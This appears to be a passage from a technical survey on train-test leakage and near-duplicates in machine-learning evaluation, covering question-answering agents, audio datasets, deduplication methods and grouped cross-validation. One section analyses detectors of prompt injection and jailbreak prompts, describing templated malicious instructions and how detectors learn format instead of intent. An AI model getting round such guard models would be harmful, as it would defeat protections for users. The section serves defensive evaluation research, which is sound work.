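The repeats probably help search agents less than they helped BART, because an agent can look up the answer. Qian and colleagues trained their own agents on generated questions, with only 25 similar pairs, and the larger one averaged 39.8% on Natural Questions. *ReSeek* (2025) reports 39.3% for the Search-R1 agent, which trained on the original questions. The two agents also differ in training method, and perhaps in size, so this comparison is only rough evidence.

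*ReSeek* tries to avoid contamination altogether with FictionalHot, a set of questions about a made-up world. Search-R1 scored 3.4% on it. But Search-o1, which relies on prompting instead of training on such questions, also fell, from 15.1% on Natural Questions to 2.0%. FictionalHot is evidently much harder for any system, so the drop does not measure leakage.

Another approach is to delete the repeats from the test set. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) compared embeddings to find the ten most similar training questions for each test question, then used a language model to judge whether any of them asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions (8.6%) and 511 of the 11,313 in TriviaQA.

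The share is smaller than in 2020 because Yang and colleagues trained on only 10,000 questions from each dataset, about an eighth of the training questions in Natural Questions. If a repeated test question has 2.8 matches in the full training set, the chance that the smaller set includes at least one of them is about 1 − 0.874^2.8, or 31%. The expected share of repeats is then about 31% of the 2020 share of 32.5%, or 10%, close to the 8.6% that the filter found.

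On the remaining questions, ordinary fine-tuning on question-answer pairs, which is how BART learned, changed the accuracy of three language models by between −0.7 and +2.6 points. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and is rewarded for correct ones, raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points. Because the repeated questions had been removed, Yang and colleagues could rule out memorised training questions as the cause of that gain.

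### Screening in newer question sets

Developers of some newer question sets screen for rewording, but their checks differ in what they compare. Haas and colleagues cleaned SimpleQA, a 2024 set of 4,326 hard factual questions, 119 of which ask when Colombian municipalities were founded. After cutting it to 3,095 questions with different sources, they removed 224 with similar embeddings and then 207 with similar wording. They compared the questions only with one another, since SimpleQA has no training set. This makes the test more varied, but a developer who trains on other questions still has to check whether those overlap with the test.

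*KARL* (2026) describes a search agent trained on questions written by a language model. For a biomedical test, the developers retrieved the 20 generated questions closest to each test question and had another language model remove any paraphrases. For BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard-to-find facts, they also removed generated questions whose answer matched an existing one. The paper describes that comparison as covering 600 validation questions, while the reported scores come from 230 others, so a generated question that repeated one of the 230 could have passed the check.

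*T-Search* (2026) uses a test set called SynthComp, whose questions each need several pieces of evidence. It removed test questions whose text closely resembled a training question, and also those built on the same combination of evidence as a training question. Two questions with almost no words in common can require the same documents and reasoning, and an agent that had learned to solve one could then solve the other.

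## Test prompts built from training templates (detectors of malicious prompts)

Many AI assistants use a separate "guard model" to check incoming text. As Narendra (2026) describes in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, the guard model usually labels each message, and each web page or document the assistant retrieves, as safe or unsafe before the assistant acts on it. Unsafe text includes harmful requests and text meant to make the assistant disobey its developer's instructions.

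Training a detector of malicious prompts takes thousands of labelled prompts, which researchers often produce by filling in templates. Prompts from one template differ only in a clause or two. A random split therefore puts prompts from the same template in both the training and test sets, even after researchers delete exact copies.

### A perfect score on a random split

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) built a dataset of 5,441 prompts this way. About 63% of them imitate a request to an application. Each of these combines one of 12 task templates, such as a request for a summary, with one of 48 short documents and an added instruction, which is either harmless or malicious. There are 576 pairs of task and document, so each pair occurs in an average of about six prompts. Akhi put both kinds of instruction inside the document and after it, so that a detector couldn't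 infer the label from the position.

Akhi then trained DeBERTa-v3, a language model related to BERT, to separate the two kinds of prompt. On a test set made up of a random 10% of the training pool, its accuracy was 100% in all three runs. Of these test prompts, 70.1% shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

The shared openings don't explain the perfect score by themselves, because an application prompt opens with the task, and the same task appears with both harmless and malicious instructions. About 66% of the training pool consists of application prompts, which probably accounts for most of the 70.1%. The label depends on the added instruction. A random split can put the same instruction in training and test inside different documents, and comparing the first 50 characters would miss that overlap.

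Akhi also tested the model on a set whose documents and instructions were all new. This set included three types of attack that were not in the training data. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for labeling every prompt malicious.

This test changed the wording and the attack types together, but Akhi's results for each category of prompt let us roughly separate the effects of the two changes. Those results come from a repeat of the experiment, in which the detector scored 75.3%.

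| Test prompts | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar types, new wording | 733 | 95% |
| Types or languages absent from training | 496 | 46% |
| All | 1,229 | 75% |

New wording lowered the score by about five points, which is the best available estimate of how much the random split inflated it. The other 20 points of the drop come from unfamiliar types of prompt, so they reflect a change of distribution instead of leakage. The detector caught all 323 reworded attacks of familiar types, and all its errors on familiar types were false alarms on one kind of harmless prompt.

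The 75% score also depends on the make-up of the test set, where 40% of the prompts were unfamiliar. If only 10% had been unfamiliar and accuracy on each part had stayed the same, the score would have been about 90%. Drops under this kind of test are therefore hard to compare between studies unless they report accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar prompts separately.

### What 24 examples taught the detector

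Akhi found that changing the amount of training data or the size of the model made no consistent difference. But adding just 24 examples of the two largest missing attack types raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5%, measured on the remaining attacks of those types plus all the harmless prompts.

Those attacks also came from a small set of templates, so the gain could have come from leakage between the 24 added examples and test attacks built from the same templates. Akhi checked this by keeping only test attacks that shared no template part with the added examples. Accuracy still rose, from 80.6% to 97.6%.

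A further test showed that the detector had learned to rely on a prompt's format rather than malicious intent. Akhi wrote 200 prompts with new structures, half of them harmless prompts in the same unusual formats as the attacks. For one of the two types, the added examples cut the share of harmless prompts that the detector classified correctly from 92.0% to 9.3%. The training data had no harmless prompts in that format, so the format alone predicted the label. Separating templates between training and test folds couldn't reveal this, because a detector can score well by flagging the format when only attacks in the test set have it.

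### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The same problem occurs on a larger scale when researchers pool datasets from different sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The detectors were logistic regression models that took as input a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt.

Fomin compared ordinary five-fold cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out testing, a form of group-aware cross-validation in which each dataset is a group. Merging two similar datasets left 17 groups. With activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. Activations from three other language models also gave AUCs above 0.99 in five-fold cross-validation, and the drops for all four models ranged from 8 to 17 points.

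Some of the drop may come from pooling, because the pooled AUC ranks prompts scored by 17 different classifiers against one another. If one classifier gives lower scores overall, the pooled AUC falls even if that classifier ranks its own test prompts well. The best cut-off between safe and unsafe varied between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. Pooling does not explain the whole drop, however, because accuracy also fell. For six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the detector had not trained on the dataset, although the two figures for each dataset come from different sets of prompts.

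### Copies between datasets and copies within them

Fomin also searched for prompts that occurred in more than one dataset. Exact duplicates made up 10.5%, all of them harmless prompts shared between datasets that contain only harmless prompts.

These duplicates can't explain the gap. Leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't eliminate the leakage they cause, although Fomin writes that it does. If a prompt occurs in two datasets, leaving out one of them keeps the other copy in the training data. In five-fold cross-validation, the other copy is in the training data only about 80% of the time. The duplicates therefore raise the scores in both tests, and perhaps slightly more when a dataset is left out. Fomin expects that removing them would widen the gap, which fits this reasoning. To keep copies of test prompts out of the training data, the split would have to keep each connected group of near-duplicates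 together, whichever datasets its members come from.

Random folds split near-copies from the same dataset between training and test, but leaving out the whole dataset keeps them together. The largest dataset, BIPIA, has 15,000 prompts that embed instructions in emails, code and tables. In another, Mosscap, more than 10,000 prompts begin with the same paragraph. Some of the 8.4-point gap for Llama is therefore probably due to leakage between near-copies, but Fomin didn't measure how much.

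### When the dataset gives away the label

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. For prompts from these 11 datasets, recognising the source is enough to infer the label, just as recognising the patient is in DAIC-WOZ. The datasets' styles are also easy to recognise. A classifier that Fomin trained to name a prompt's source was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets.

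The gap in accuracy was 12.5 points on five datasets that mix harmless and malicious prompts, so datasets with a single label are not the only cause. One possible reason is that dataset builders disagree about what counts as malicious. Another is that they collect harmless and malicious prompts from different places, so the two differ in style.

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a detector rely less on which dataset a prompt came from. They changed accuracy on left-out datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 points. Accuracy fell most when Fomin removed the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, which suggests that those directions also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious. Researchers who tried to remove speaker identity from depression detectors had similar difficulty. Fomin doesn't claim to have found the cause of the gap, because switching off 14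 features that seemed specific to particular datasets changed AUC by only 0.1 points.

When Fomin left out whole categories of prompts instead of single datasets, accuracy fell by another 2.6 points. The largest drop was for plainly harmful requests, from 71.1% to 44.6%. That category has two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, so when Fomin left out only one, the detector could still train on the other. The detector's unfamiliarity with the category may not be the only reason for the drop. Narendra excluded both datasets after finding that about 15% of AdvBench and 10% of HarmBench closely paraphrased prompts in other attack collections. Fomin's search found no exact copies of malicious prompts between datasets, but training on paraphrases in one may have helped the detector with the other.

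### Removing the copies before changing the source

Detectors can do much worse on new sources than on a random split even after exact copies are removed. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, removed exact copies from a pool of nine sources, then split the prompts either at random or by source, with four sources for training and five for testing. DeBERTa-v3's accuracy was 96.1% on the random split and 48.9% on new sources. The test on new sources had 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 harmless ones, so recall, the share of attacks detected, is a fairer comparison. Recall fell from 95.5% to 47.9% for DeBERTa-v3 and from 97.1% to 66.5% for Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model. Leakage may still account for part of these drops, because removing exact copies leaves in different prompts built from the same template.

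The study also mixes up the two kinds of split in one comparison. Majhi and colleagues report that Gemma reached an F1 of 0.997 on the five new sources after training on the random split, compared with 0.795 after training on the other four sources. But the random split draws on all nine sources and puts 70% of the prompts in training. Most of the "new" test prompts should therefore have been in Gemma's training data, so 0.997 is not an estimate of performance on new sources.

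Narendra limited near-copies between sources. A source qualified only if at most 5% of its prompts shared a sequence of 13 words with other sources of the same class, and at most 5% had a close paraphrase in those sources. In the final selection, both figures were below 1% for every source. Narendra left out one source of attacks and one of harmless prompts at a time, and trained a simple classifier on the activations of four guard models. Its UAR on the held-out sources was between 77% and 92%, depending on the guard and the kind of attack. Near-copies can't have raised these scores much. Narendra doesn't report a random split, so the results don't show how much it would have overstated performance.

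Withholding an attack type from training doesn't always make a test hard. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, left out one type at a time and trained BERT on the rest. The model missed between 0% and 8% of the attacks in the left-out type, compared with 1.7% under a random split. The types with near-perfect scores had closely related attacks in the training data, and the 8% miss rate was for the type that differed most from the others.

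Their test was easier than Akhi's in other ways. Nearly all the prompts came from one collection, so the style of the source was the same in training and testing. A classifier with an accuracy of just over 80% had assigned most of the type labels, so some attacks of the left-out type probably remained in training with the wrong label.

### A stable score after removing copies

Researchers can check whether a trained detector's test prompts overlap with its training data, then rescore the detector without the overlapping prompts. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) did this in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* for a small detector that handles Russian and English. In four of their test sets, 21.3%, 27.1%, 10.0% and 3.2% of the prompts overlapped with the training data. Removing 199 exact matches from one set changed the F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230. Most other scores changed by at most 0.017.

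This stability is weak evidence that the detector generalises. In the set with 27.1% overlap, it had missed only four of 4,417 attacks, so removing prompts could hardly change its recall of 0.999. The remaining prompts also came from a source used for training, so the detector could still benefit from the style they shared with the training data. Oblakov and colleagues say that the 0.999 is not an independent estimate of generalisation.

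The search can also miss overlap. The English version of that test set is a translation of the same prompts, but the search found an overlap of only 0.07% because it compared word sequences within one language. A lower score after removing overlapping prompts does not prove leakage either. When Oblakov and colleagues dropped an entire attack category that overlapped with training, recall fell from 0.806 to 0.784, but dropping it also changed the mix of attacks in the test.

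### Which score suits which use

Measuring leakage and distribution change separately takes three tests of the same kind of detector. The first uses a random split. The second keeps near-copies and prompts built from the same template in the same fold, but draws training and test data from the same sources. The third leaves whole sources or attack types out of training. The drop in performance from the first test to the second estimates the effect of leakage, and the drop from the second to the third estimates the effect of unfamiliar data. Akhi's results come closest to this design.

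| Test | What is new to the detector | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Little | Recognition of prompts that people reuse with small changes |
| Split by template or near-duplicate | Wording | Performance on new prompts of known types from known sources |
| Attack type left out | Type of attack | Performance when a new type first appears |
| Dataset left out | Source, with its style and often its attacks | Performance in a new product or on a new stream of text |

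A random split is defensible for a filter meant to catch known prompts that circulate online, for the same reason that near-copies belonged in the test for JsNice. Most developers want to know how a detector will do on text from their own users, and holding out whole datasets comes closer to measuring this. The estimate still depends on the choice of datasets, as Fomin points out. It will be too high if the datasets share a method of construction, and it may be wrong in either direction if they don't resemble the text the detector will receive. It also doesn't measure how well the detector handles attackers who adapt to it.

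The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of split. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, distinguish between ranking prompts by risk, which AUC measures, and deciding which ones to block. They also found that the best detector changed from one test setting to another. Fomin's Llama detector, at its default cut-off, flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts in datasets left out of training. If one prompt in a thousand were malicious, it would raise about 68,000 false alarms per million prompts and catch at most 1,000 attacks.

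## How to find the groups and near-duplicates in a dataset

Wen, Zhang and Tan missed the repeated plays in IEMOCAP because they searched only for identical dialogues. Every search method misses some kinds of overlap, so researchers need several. It makes sense to start with the ones that take the least effort.

### Recorded metadata

Many datasets list the speaker, script or source recording of each sample, either in a table or in the file names. Samples with the same entry form a group, and finding them takes a few lines of code.

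Metadata may not identify the real groups in a dataset, however. Wu (2026), in *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, audited four public collections of infant cries and derived group labels from the metadata available in each. In donateacry, the label identified the uploader's device rather than the infant. In the Baby Crying Sound Dataset, the only identifier was unique to each clip, so each of the 207 clips formed its own group and a split by group was no different from a random split.

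Researchers also sometimes leave useful metadata unused. In *Advancing STT for Low-Resource Real-World Speech*, D'Intino and Hutter (2025) cut 303 hours of Swiss German radio and television into samples of up to 30 seconds. They acknowledge that the same broadcasts and speakers can appear in both training and test, and explain that they had no speaker labels. But their metadata names the original audio file of every sample, so they could have put all samples from the same file in either training or test.

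### Exact hashes

A hash function turns a file into a short code. Identical files always get the same code, and files that differ in even one byte almost never share one. Hashing needs only one pass through the data, and sorting the files by code puts the copies next to each other.

Wu matched files by hash and by name and found that 1,247 of the 2,828 files in the four collections were copies, partly because one collection had repackaged another. In 349 cases, copies of the same audio had different labels, such as "hungry" in one collection and "discomfort" in another. If such copies fall on both sides of a split, a model that memorises the training label will get the test copy wrong, so this kind of overlap lowers the score.

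Any small change to a file changes its hash, so hashing misses copies that are not identical. Researchers can catch more copies by converting text to lower case and removing punctuation and speaker labels before hashing, or by hashing the decoded sound instead of the audio file. A recording that someone has trimmed or compressed again will still get a different hash.

### Shared word sequences and MinHash

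For text, the next step is to search for sequences of words that two samples share. The sequences need to be long enough to avoid accidental matches but short enough to catch edited copies. For example, changing the fifth word of a ten-word sentence leaves no run of six unchanged words.

Counting all the words or sequences that two samples share is less brittle. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B, a close relative of the word-overlap ratio that Wen, Luo and Mou used on DailyDialog:

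J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" from Natural Questions has a near-duplicate in training with "the movie" in place of "pink floyd". The two questions share six of their eight distinct words, so J = 6/8 = 0.75. If the sets contain three-word sequences instead of words, the questions share two of ten, and J is only 0.2. A threshold on J can therefore only be interpreted if the unit is also given.

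Comparing every pair is slow, since 100,000 samples make about five billion pairs. MinHash speeds this up by replacing each set with a short list of numbers. Suppose we shuffle the eight words from the two questions and, for each question, note the first word in the shuffled list that occurs in it. The two noted words are the same unless "floyd" or "movie" comes first, so they match with probability 6/8, which is J. After 128 shuffles, the share of matches estimates J with a standard error of about 0.04 in this example. A program uses 128 hash functions instead of shuffles. Each function gives every word a pseudo-random number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each text.

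Locality-sensitive hashing avoids comparing most pairs. The program cuts each list of 128 numbers into 32 blocks of four and compares two texts only if at least one block is the same in both. The chance that a pair is compared is 1 − (1 − J⁴)³², which is nearly 100% for J = 0.75, 87% for J = 0.5 and 5% for J = 0.2.

Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, used MinHash to look for the books behind LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, in the Pile, a public text collection for training language models. The search found copies with small differences, such as a missing word. MinHash can't find paraphrases, because the sets it compares then have little in common.

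### Nearest neighbours among embeddings

Comparing embeddings can reveal reworded copies, as it did for the repeated sentences in CLSE. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u · v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction. This step takes more compute because a neural network has to process every sample.

Wu used it to search for cross-collection copies that hashing had missed. Wu found 157 pairs of clips between donateacry and a collection called CryClass with a cosine similarity above 0.98, including 15 above 0.99. A second model also rated the 15 closest pairs as very similar, and Wu concludes that CryClass contains re-encoded or trimmed copies of donateacry clips.

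The drawback of embeddings is that their similarity depends on what the model learned to represent. Recordings of two different babies crying, made on similar phones, may get nearly the same embedding even though they are unrelated.

### Audio fingerprints and cross-correlation

An audio fingerprint summarises how a recording's energy is spread over time and frequency. Wu's fingerprints have 64 bits, and small changes in the sound flip only a few of them. Wu counted two clips as a match if their fingerprints differed by at most one bit.

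Cross-correlation compares the sound waves themselves. The program slides one recording x along the other, y, and at each shift s computes

r(s) = Σ x(t) y(t + s) / √(Σ x(t)² × Σ y(t)²).

The highest value is 1 if the recordings are identical, even if one starts later than the other. The calculation is slow, so Wu ran it only on pairs that the fingerprints or embeddings had already flagged, with a threshold of 0.80. The table shows how many pairs each method found between the training and test data of the same collection.

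| Method | donateacry | Baby Crying Sound Dataset | CryClass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fingerprint | 8 | 12 | 42 |
| Embedding (cosine above 0.995) | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Cross-correlation of flagged pairs | 0 | 5 | 13 |

The 13 pairs in CryClass have the same sound wave with no time shift, but their files have different hashes, probably because someone exported the recordings a second time. The embedding search found at most seven of these pairs, so its threshold was too strict. The five pairs in the Baby Crying Sound Dataset are slices of one long recording of a laugh, starting one or two seconds apart. Cross-correlation confirmed none of the eight fingerprint matches in donateacry.

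None of these methods can link two different cries by the same baby, or two actors reading the same line. Only metadata or a transcript would reveal that.

### Scores before and after removing 65 clips

Wu then removed the 65 test clips that any of the four methods had flagged: 8 of 78 in donateacry, 13 of 30 in the Baby Crying Sound Dataset and 44 of 120 in CryClass. The table gives the macro F1 for separating pain from everything else, before and after the removal. Each system is a simple classifier on fixed features, and Wu tested it on the collection it was trained on.

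| Features | donateacry | Baby Crying Sound Dataset | CryClass |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 0.422 → 0.417 | 0.944 → 0.924 | 0.730 → 0.732 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.571 → 0.577 | 0.833 → 0.837 | 0.736 → 0.751 |
| CLAP | 0.508 → 0.506 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.829 → 0.783 |
| AST | 0.521 → 0.449 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.798 → 0.769 |
| Hand-designed | 0.435 → 0.431 | 0.944 → 0.924 | 0.816 → 0.763 |

Wu concludes that the copies did not systematically inflate the scores. This seems right for donateacry, where the one large drop came from removing eight clips that may not be copies. The result for CryClass is less clear, because three of the five systems lost 0.03 to 0.05. With only 76 test clips left, drops of that size could be chance or mild leakage. Simple classifiers on fixed features have little capacity to memorise individual clips, so a large network trained on the same split might have gained more from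 the copies.

### Joining pairs into groups

The matching pairs found by a search have to be merged into groups before the data is split. If sample A matches B and B matches C, all three have to stay on the same side of the split, even if A and C don't match directly. The standard solution treats samples as points and draws a line between every matching pair. Each set of points connected by lines, directly or through other points, is called a connected component and becomes one group. A program can build the components by starting with each sample in its own group and merging two groups whenever a pair links them. The pairs can come from several methods at once, such as shared patient numbers and matching fingerprints.

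Chains can merge samples that have nothing in common. With single words as the unit and a threshold of J = 0.6, each sentence below matches the next:

1. The red car stopped
2. The red car started
3. The red bus started
4. The old bus started
5. An old bus started

The first and last sentences share no words, but all five end up in one group. In a large dataset, such chains can link most of the samples into one group. In JTES, linking recordings by both speaker and sentence would put all 20,000 in one group, because every speaker read every sentence.

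An implausibly large group is a warning sign. Researchers can respond by raising the similarity threshold or by requiring every member of a group to match every other member. The second option breaks up chains but leaves some matching pairs in different groups, so some leakage returns.

### Choosing the threshold

The number of pairs Wu's search found depended heavily on the threshold. Between donateacry and CryClass, 15 pairs had a cosine above 0.99, 157 above 0.98 and 1,592 above 0.95. Over all the collections, the 0.98 threshold gave 159 pairs involving 312 clips, so few clips appeared in more than one pair, as one would expect of copies. At 0.95, each donateacry clip matched an average of 3.5 CryClass clips. If those matches were scattered at random, they would connect about nine in ten clips from the two collections into a single group. Real matches are more clustered, but most of the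 1,592 are probably similar cries rather than copies.

The best way to set a similarity threshold is to look at pairs of samples. A researcher can sort the pairs by similarity, read or listen to a few dozen at each level, and find the level that separates true copies from pairs that are similar by chance. Tseng and colleagues did this for their book search and found that the duplicates were the pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.7. Whole books are an easy case because two different books share very little text. With short sentences or recorded cries, true copies and chance matches will overlap over a wide range of similarity.

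The right threshold also depends on what the researcher does with the matches. If the researcher only keeps matching samples on the same side of a split, a low threshold is safer, up to the point where chains of matches form, because a false match does little harm while a missed one causes leakage. If the researcher deletes matches, a higher threshold makes sense because each false match removes good data.

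### How much near-copies add to exact copies

Exact copies are easy to find, so it matters how much leakage remains after they are removed. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) studied this in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* using SecretBench, a dataset for training programs to find passwords and keys left in code. Each sample was the 200 characters before and after a possible secret. They used the same near-duplicate detector as Allamanis, which flags two pieces of code if the Jaccard similarity of their names and values is above 0.8 when compared as sets and above 0.7 when repeats are counted.

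Of the 97,479 samples, 69.3% had an exact copy elsewhere in the dataset and another 8.7% had only a near-copy. Soltaniani and Ghafari then trained four models on a subset of 23,352 samples in three ways: leaving everything in, keeping one sample from each set of exact copies, or testing only on samples with no exact or near-copy. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

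| Model | All copies left in | One of each exact copy | Tested on unique samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, fully trained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GraphCodeBERT, frozen | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| LSTM | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Removing the exact copies lowered the scores by 0.05 to 0.12. Testing on unique samples lowered the three neural networks' scores by another 0.02 to 0.05 and the random forest's by another 0.12. For the networks, removing the exact copies, the easier step, eliminated most of the apparent inflation.

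The columns are not strictly comparable, because the test samples and the amount of training data differ between them, and samples without any copy may be unusually hard. The near-copy search also skipped the 13,779 samples that had an exact copy, all of which were in the training data for the last column. A supposedly unique test sample could therefore still have a near-copy among them.

### A check that needs no threshold

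The lookup baseline needs no threshold because it always uses the most similar training sample, however weak the match. If it scores well above chance, the researcher has to explain why.

The baseline is most informative when its input should be unrelated to the label, as with the transcripts in CLSE. For a diagnosis, the input could be a speaker embedding, and for any task it could be the file length. If the input could legitimately predict the label, a high score is ambiguous. The researcher can then run the baseline under both a random and a group-aware split, and the difference between the two scores shows how much of the random-split score came from the groups.

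A split can have leakage even when a baseline scores low on it. A baseline that matched voices would have failed on EARS, even though the training data contained altered copies of test clips.

### Overlap with a pretrained model's data

Researchers can only split the data they have, but a pretrained model may already have been trained on the test samples. Tseng and colleagues found that the Pile contained the text of 6,873 of the 11,126 sentences in LibriSpeech's validation and test sets.

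To measure the effect of this leakage, researchers trained language models with and without books that contain LibriSpeech sentences, and built speech recognisers on top. The recognisers that used the largest models gave the leaked sentences a higher probability if the books had been in the training data, but their error rates hardly changed. On one test set, the share of wrong words fell from 3.94% to 3.50% for leaked sentences and from 3.96% to 3.61% for the others. The recording already contains most of the information a recogniser needs, so memorised text adds little.

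Memorised text could matter more for answering questions. In *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models partly on artificial speech made from web text and tested them on spoken four-choice questions. They then searched the web text for any sequence of 6 to 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occurred in a test question or its answer. The search flagged 4 of 1,000 questions in one test set, 25 of 1,000 in another and 23 of 300 in the third. Some matches were accidental, such as the phrase "in the 1920s and early 1930s", which linked a question about Germany's government to a text about an American pilot.

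Udandarao and colleagues removed the flagged questions and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy after removing the same number of questions at random. The drop in accuracy was significant at the 1% level in only one of 12 comparisons. In that comparison, the model's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 48.0%, which means it had answered 18 of the 23 flagged questions correctly (78%).

Udandarao and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain why artificial speech improved the models. This holds for their best mixture, which gained 19 points on the 300-question test and showed no sign of inflation. Another mixture gained 2.0 points on that test, but it scored 2.1 points lower when the flagged questions were removed than when random questions were removed, so leakage could account for its whole gain. Scoring the model trained without artificial speech on the same reduced test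 would show whether it does. The search covered only the text used to make the artificial speech, not the web recordings or the data used to train the language model they started from.

Akeret (2026), in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, concludes that contamination has made the best published systems for Swiss German speech recognition look substantially more accurate than they are. Those systems have word error rates of 17.1% and 17.5%, where the rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the correct text. Akeret trained OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on a public test set called ASGDTS and then tested it on 200 of the same recordings. The error rate fell from 25.7% to 13.9%. Training on 1,367 hours of other speech lowered it only from 28.6% to 25.6% on the full test set.

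The experiment shows what training on a test set can do, but it doesn't show that anyone else did so. The 17.5% comes from Michaud's model description, *Whisper Large V3 Turbo (Swiss German Fine-Tuned with QLoRa)*, which says that the model was "trained and evaluated" on five datasets, including ASGDTS. It doesn't specify which were used for training, so the claim that the model was trained on ASGDTS is plausible but unproven. It also doesn't present 17.5% as a score on ASGDTS. Its results table gives an average error of 16.7% over all the datasets and lists 17.5% in a column labelled "SD", which probably stands for standard deviation.

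The 17.1% figure comes from D'Intino and Hutter, who tested on their own broadcasts instead of ASGDTS. The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that speakers and broadcasts can appear on both sides of the split. Training also helped on the six of their 44 test hours that came from stations absent from the training data, so familiar voices don't fully explain the improvement. People made the reference transcripts by correcting Whisper output, which probably favours Whisper's wording.

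Akeret also describes a kind of overlap that no split can remove. An earlier version of Whisper produced "Untertitel von SWISS TXT", a subtitle credit, when it processed the title music of Swiss television programmes. Nobody speaks the credit aloud, so Whisper probably trained on Swiss broadcasts with their subtitles. D'Intino and Hutter noticed similar signs. OpenAI has not released Whisper's training data, so nobody can search it for the test recordings. D'Intino and Hutter's metadata includes the date of each recording, so they could separately score broadcasts that first aired after Whisper's release.

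## How to split by speaker, script or duplicate group

Once every sample has a group label, such as a speaker number, a few lines of code can keep each group on one side of a split. Researchers can still split at random by accident, because some convenient functions ignore groups. According to the scikit-learn manual, one of these is `train_test_split`, the library's shortcut for setting aside a test set. Another is `StratifiedKFold`, which gives every fold the same mix of classes. If a researcher passes it group labels, scikit-learn prints a warning and makes the folds without them.

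### Grouped k-fold

The function GroupKFold makes folds from whole groups:

1. Count the samples in each group and sort the groups from largest to smallest.
2. Start with k empty folds.
3. Put the largest remaining group into the fold with the fewest samples so far.
4. Repeat step 3 until every group is in a fold.

Suppose six people, two of them depressed, made 21 recordings. The table shows where GroupKFold and a class-balanced version of it put each person when k = 2.

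| Person | Recordings | Depressed | GroupKFold | StratifiedGroupKFold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Yes | Fold 1 | Fold 1 |
| B | 5 | No | Fold 2 | Fold 2 |
| C | 4 | No | Fold 2 | Fold 1 |
| D | 3 | Yes | Fold 1 | Fold 2 |
| E | 2 | No | Fold 1 | Fold 1 |
| F | 1 | No | Fold 2 | Fold 2 |

Person A goes into fold 1 and B into fold 2. C joins B because fold 2 has five recordings and fold 1 has six. D goes into fold 1, which leaves nine recordings in each fold, and E and F bring the folds to 11 and 10. The sizes are as even as they can be, but both depressed people are in fold 1, so the model tested on that fold has trained on nobody with depression.

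GroupKFold produces the same folds from the same data unless the researcher turns on shuffle. With shuffle on, it assigns groups to folds at random and gives each fold about the same number of groups, whatever their sizes. The scikit-learn reference page for *GroupKFold* reverses this, stating that folds have similar numbers of samples when shuffle is on, but the code balances sample numbers only when shuffle is off.

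### Balancing the classes

StratifiedGroupKFold also keeps groups whole, but it chooses folds by class:

1. Count each group's samples in each class.
2. Sort the groups by the standard deviation of those counts, so that large groups dominated by one class come first.
3. Try the next group in every fold. Each time, work out what share of each class's samples would be in each fold, take the standard deviation of the shares across folds, and average it over the classes.
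4. Put the group where this average is lowest. If there is a tie, choose the fold with fewer samples.

Before D is assigned, fold 1 contains A and C, and fold 2 contains B. Adding D to fold 1 would give the folds 100% and 0% of the depressed recordings, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding D to fold 2 gives them 67% and 33%, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so D goes into fold 2. Fold 1 then has six depressed recordings and six others, and fold 2 has three depressed recordings and six others. Because only two people are depressed, no split that keeps each person in one fold could balance the depressed recordings better.

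The algorithm never moves a group after placing it, so it can miss a better arrangement. The manual recommends plain GroupKFold when all groups have a similar mix of classes, as the speakers in JTES do.

### Leaving out one group at a time

LeaveOneGroupOut uses each group as the test set once. This requires one model per group, so splitting by speaker takes ten models for EMO-DB and 100 for JTES. Each model trains on nearly all the data, which helps when there are few groups.

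The method is awkward when each person has only one label, as in DAIC-WOZ, because every test set contains a single class and its AUC is undefined. Researchers have to pool the predictions of all the models before calculating AUC, although a score of 0.6 from one model may not mean the same as 0.6 from another.

LeavePGroupsOut holds out every possible combination of P groups in turn. Holding out four of CLSE's 26 speakers at a time would take 14,950 training runs. GroupShuffleSplit draws a random selection of these combinations, so a researcher can stop after 50 or 100. This fits Varoquaux's advice to repeatedly hold out 10% to 20% of the data. The test sets are drawn independently, so some groups may be in several of them and others in none.

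### Splitting by speaker and sentence together

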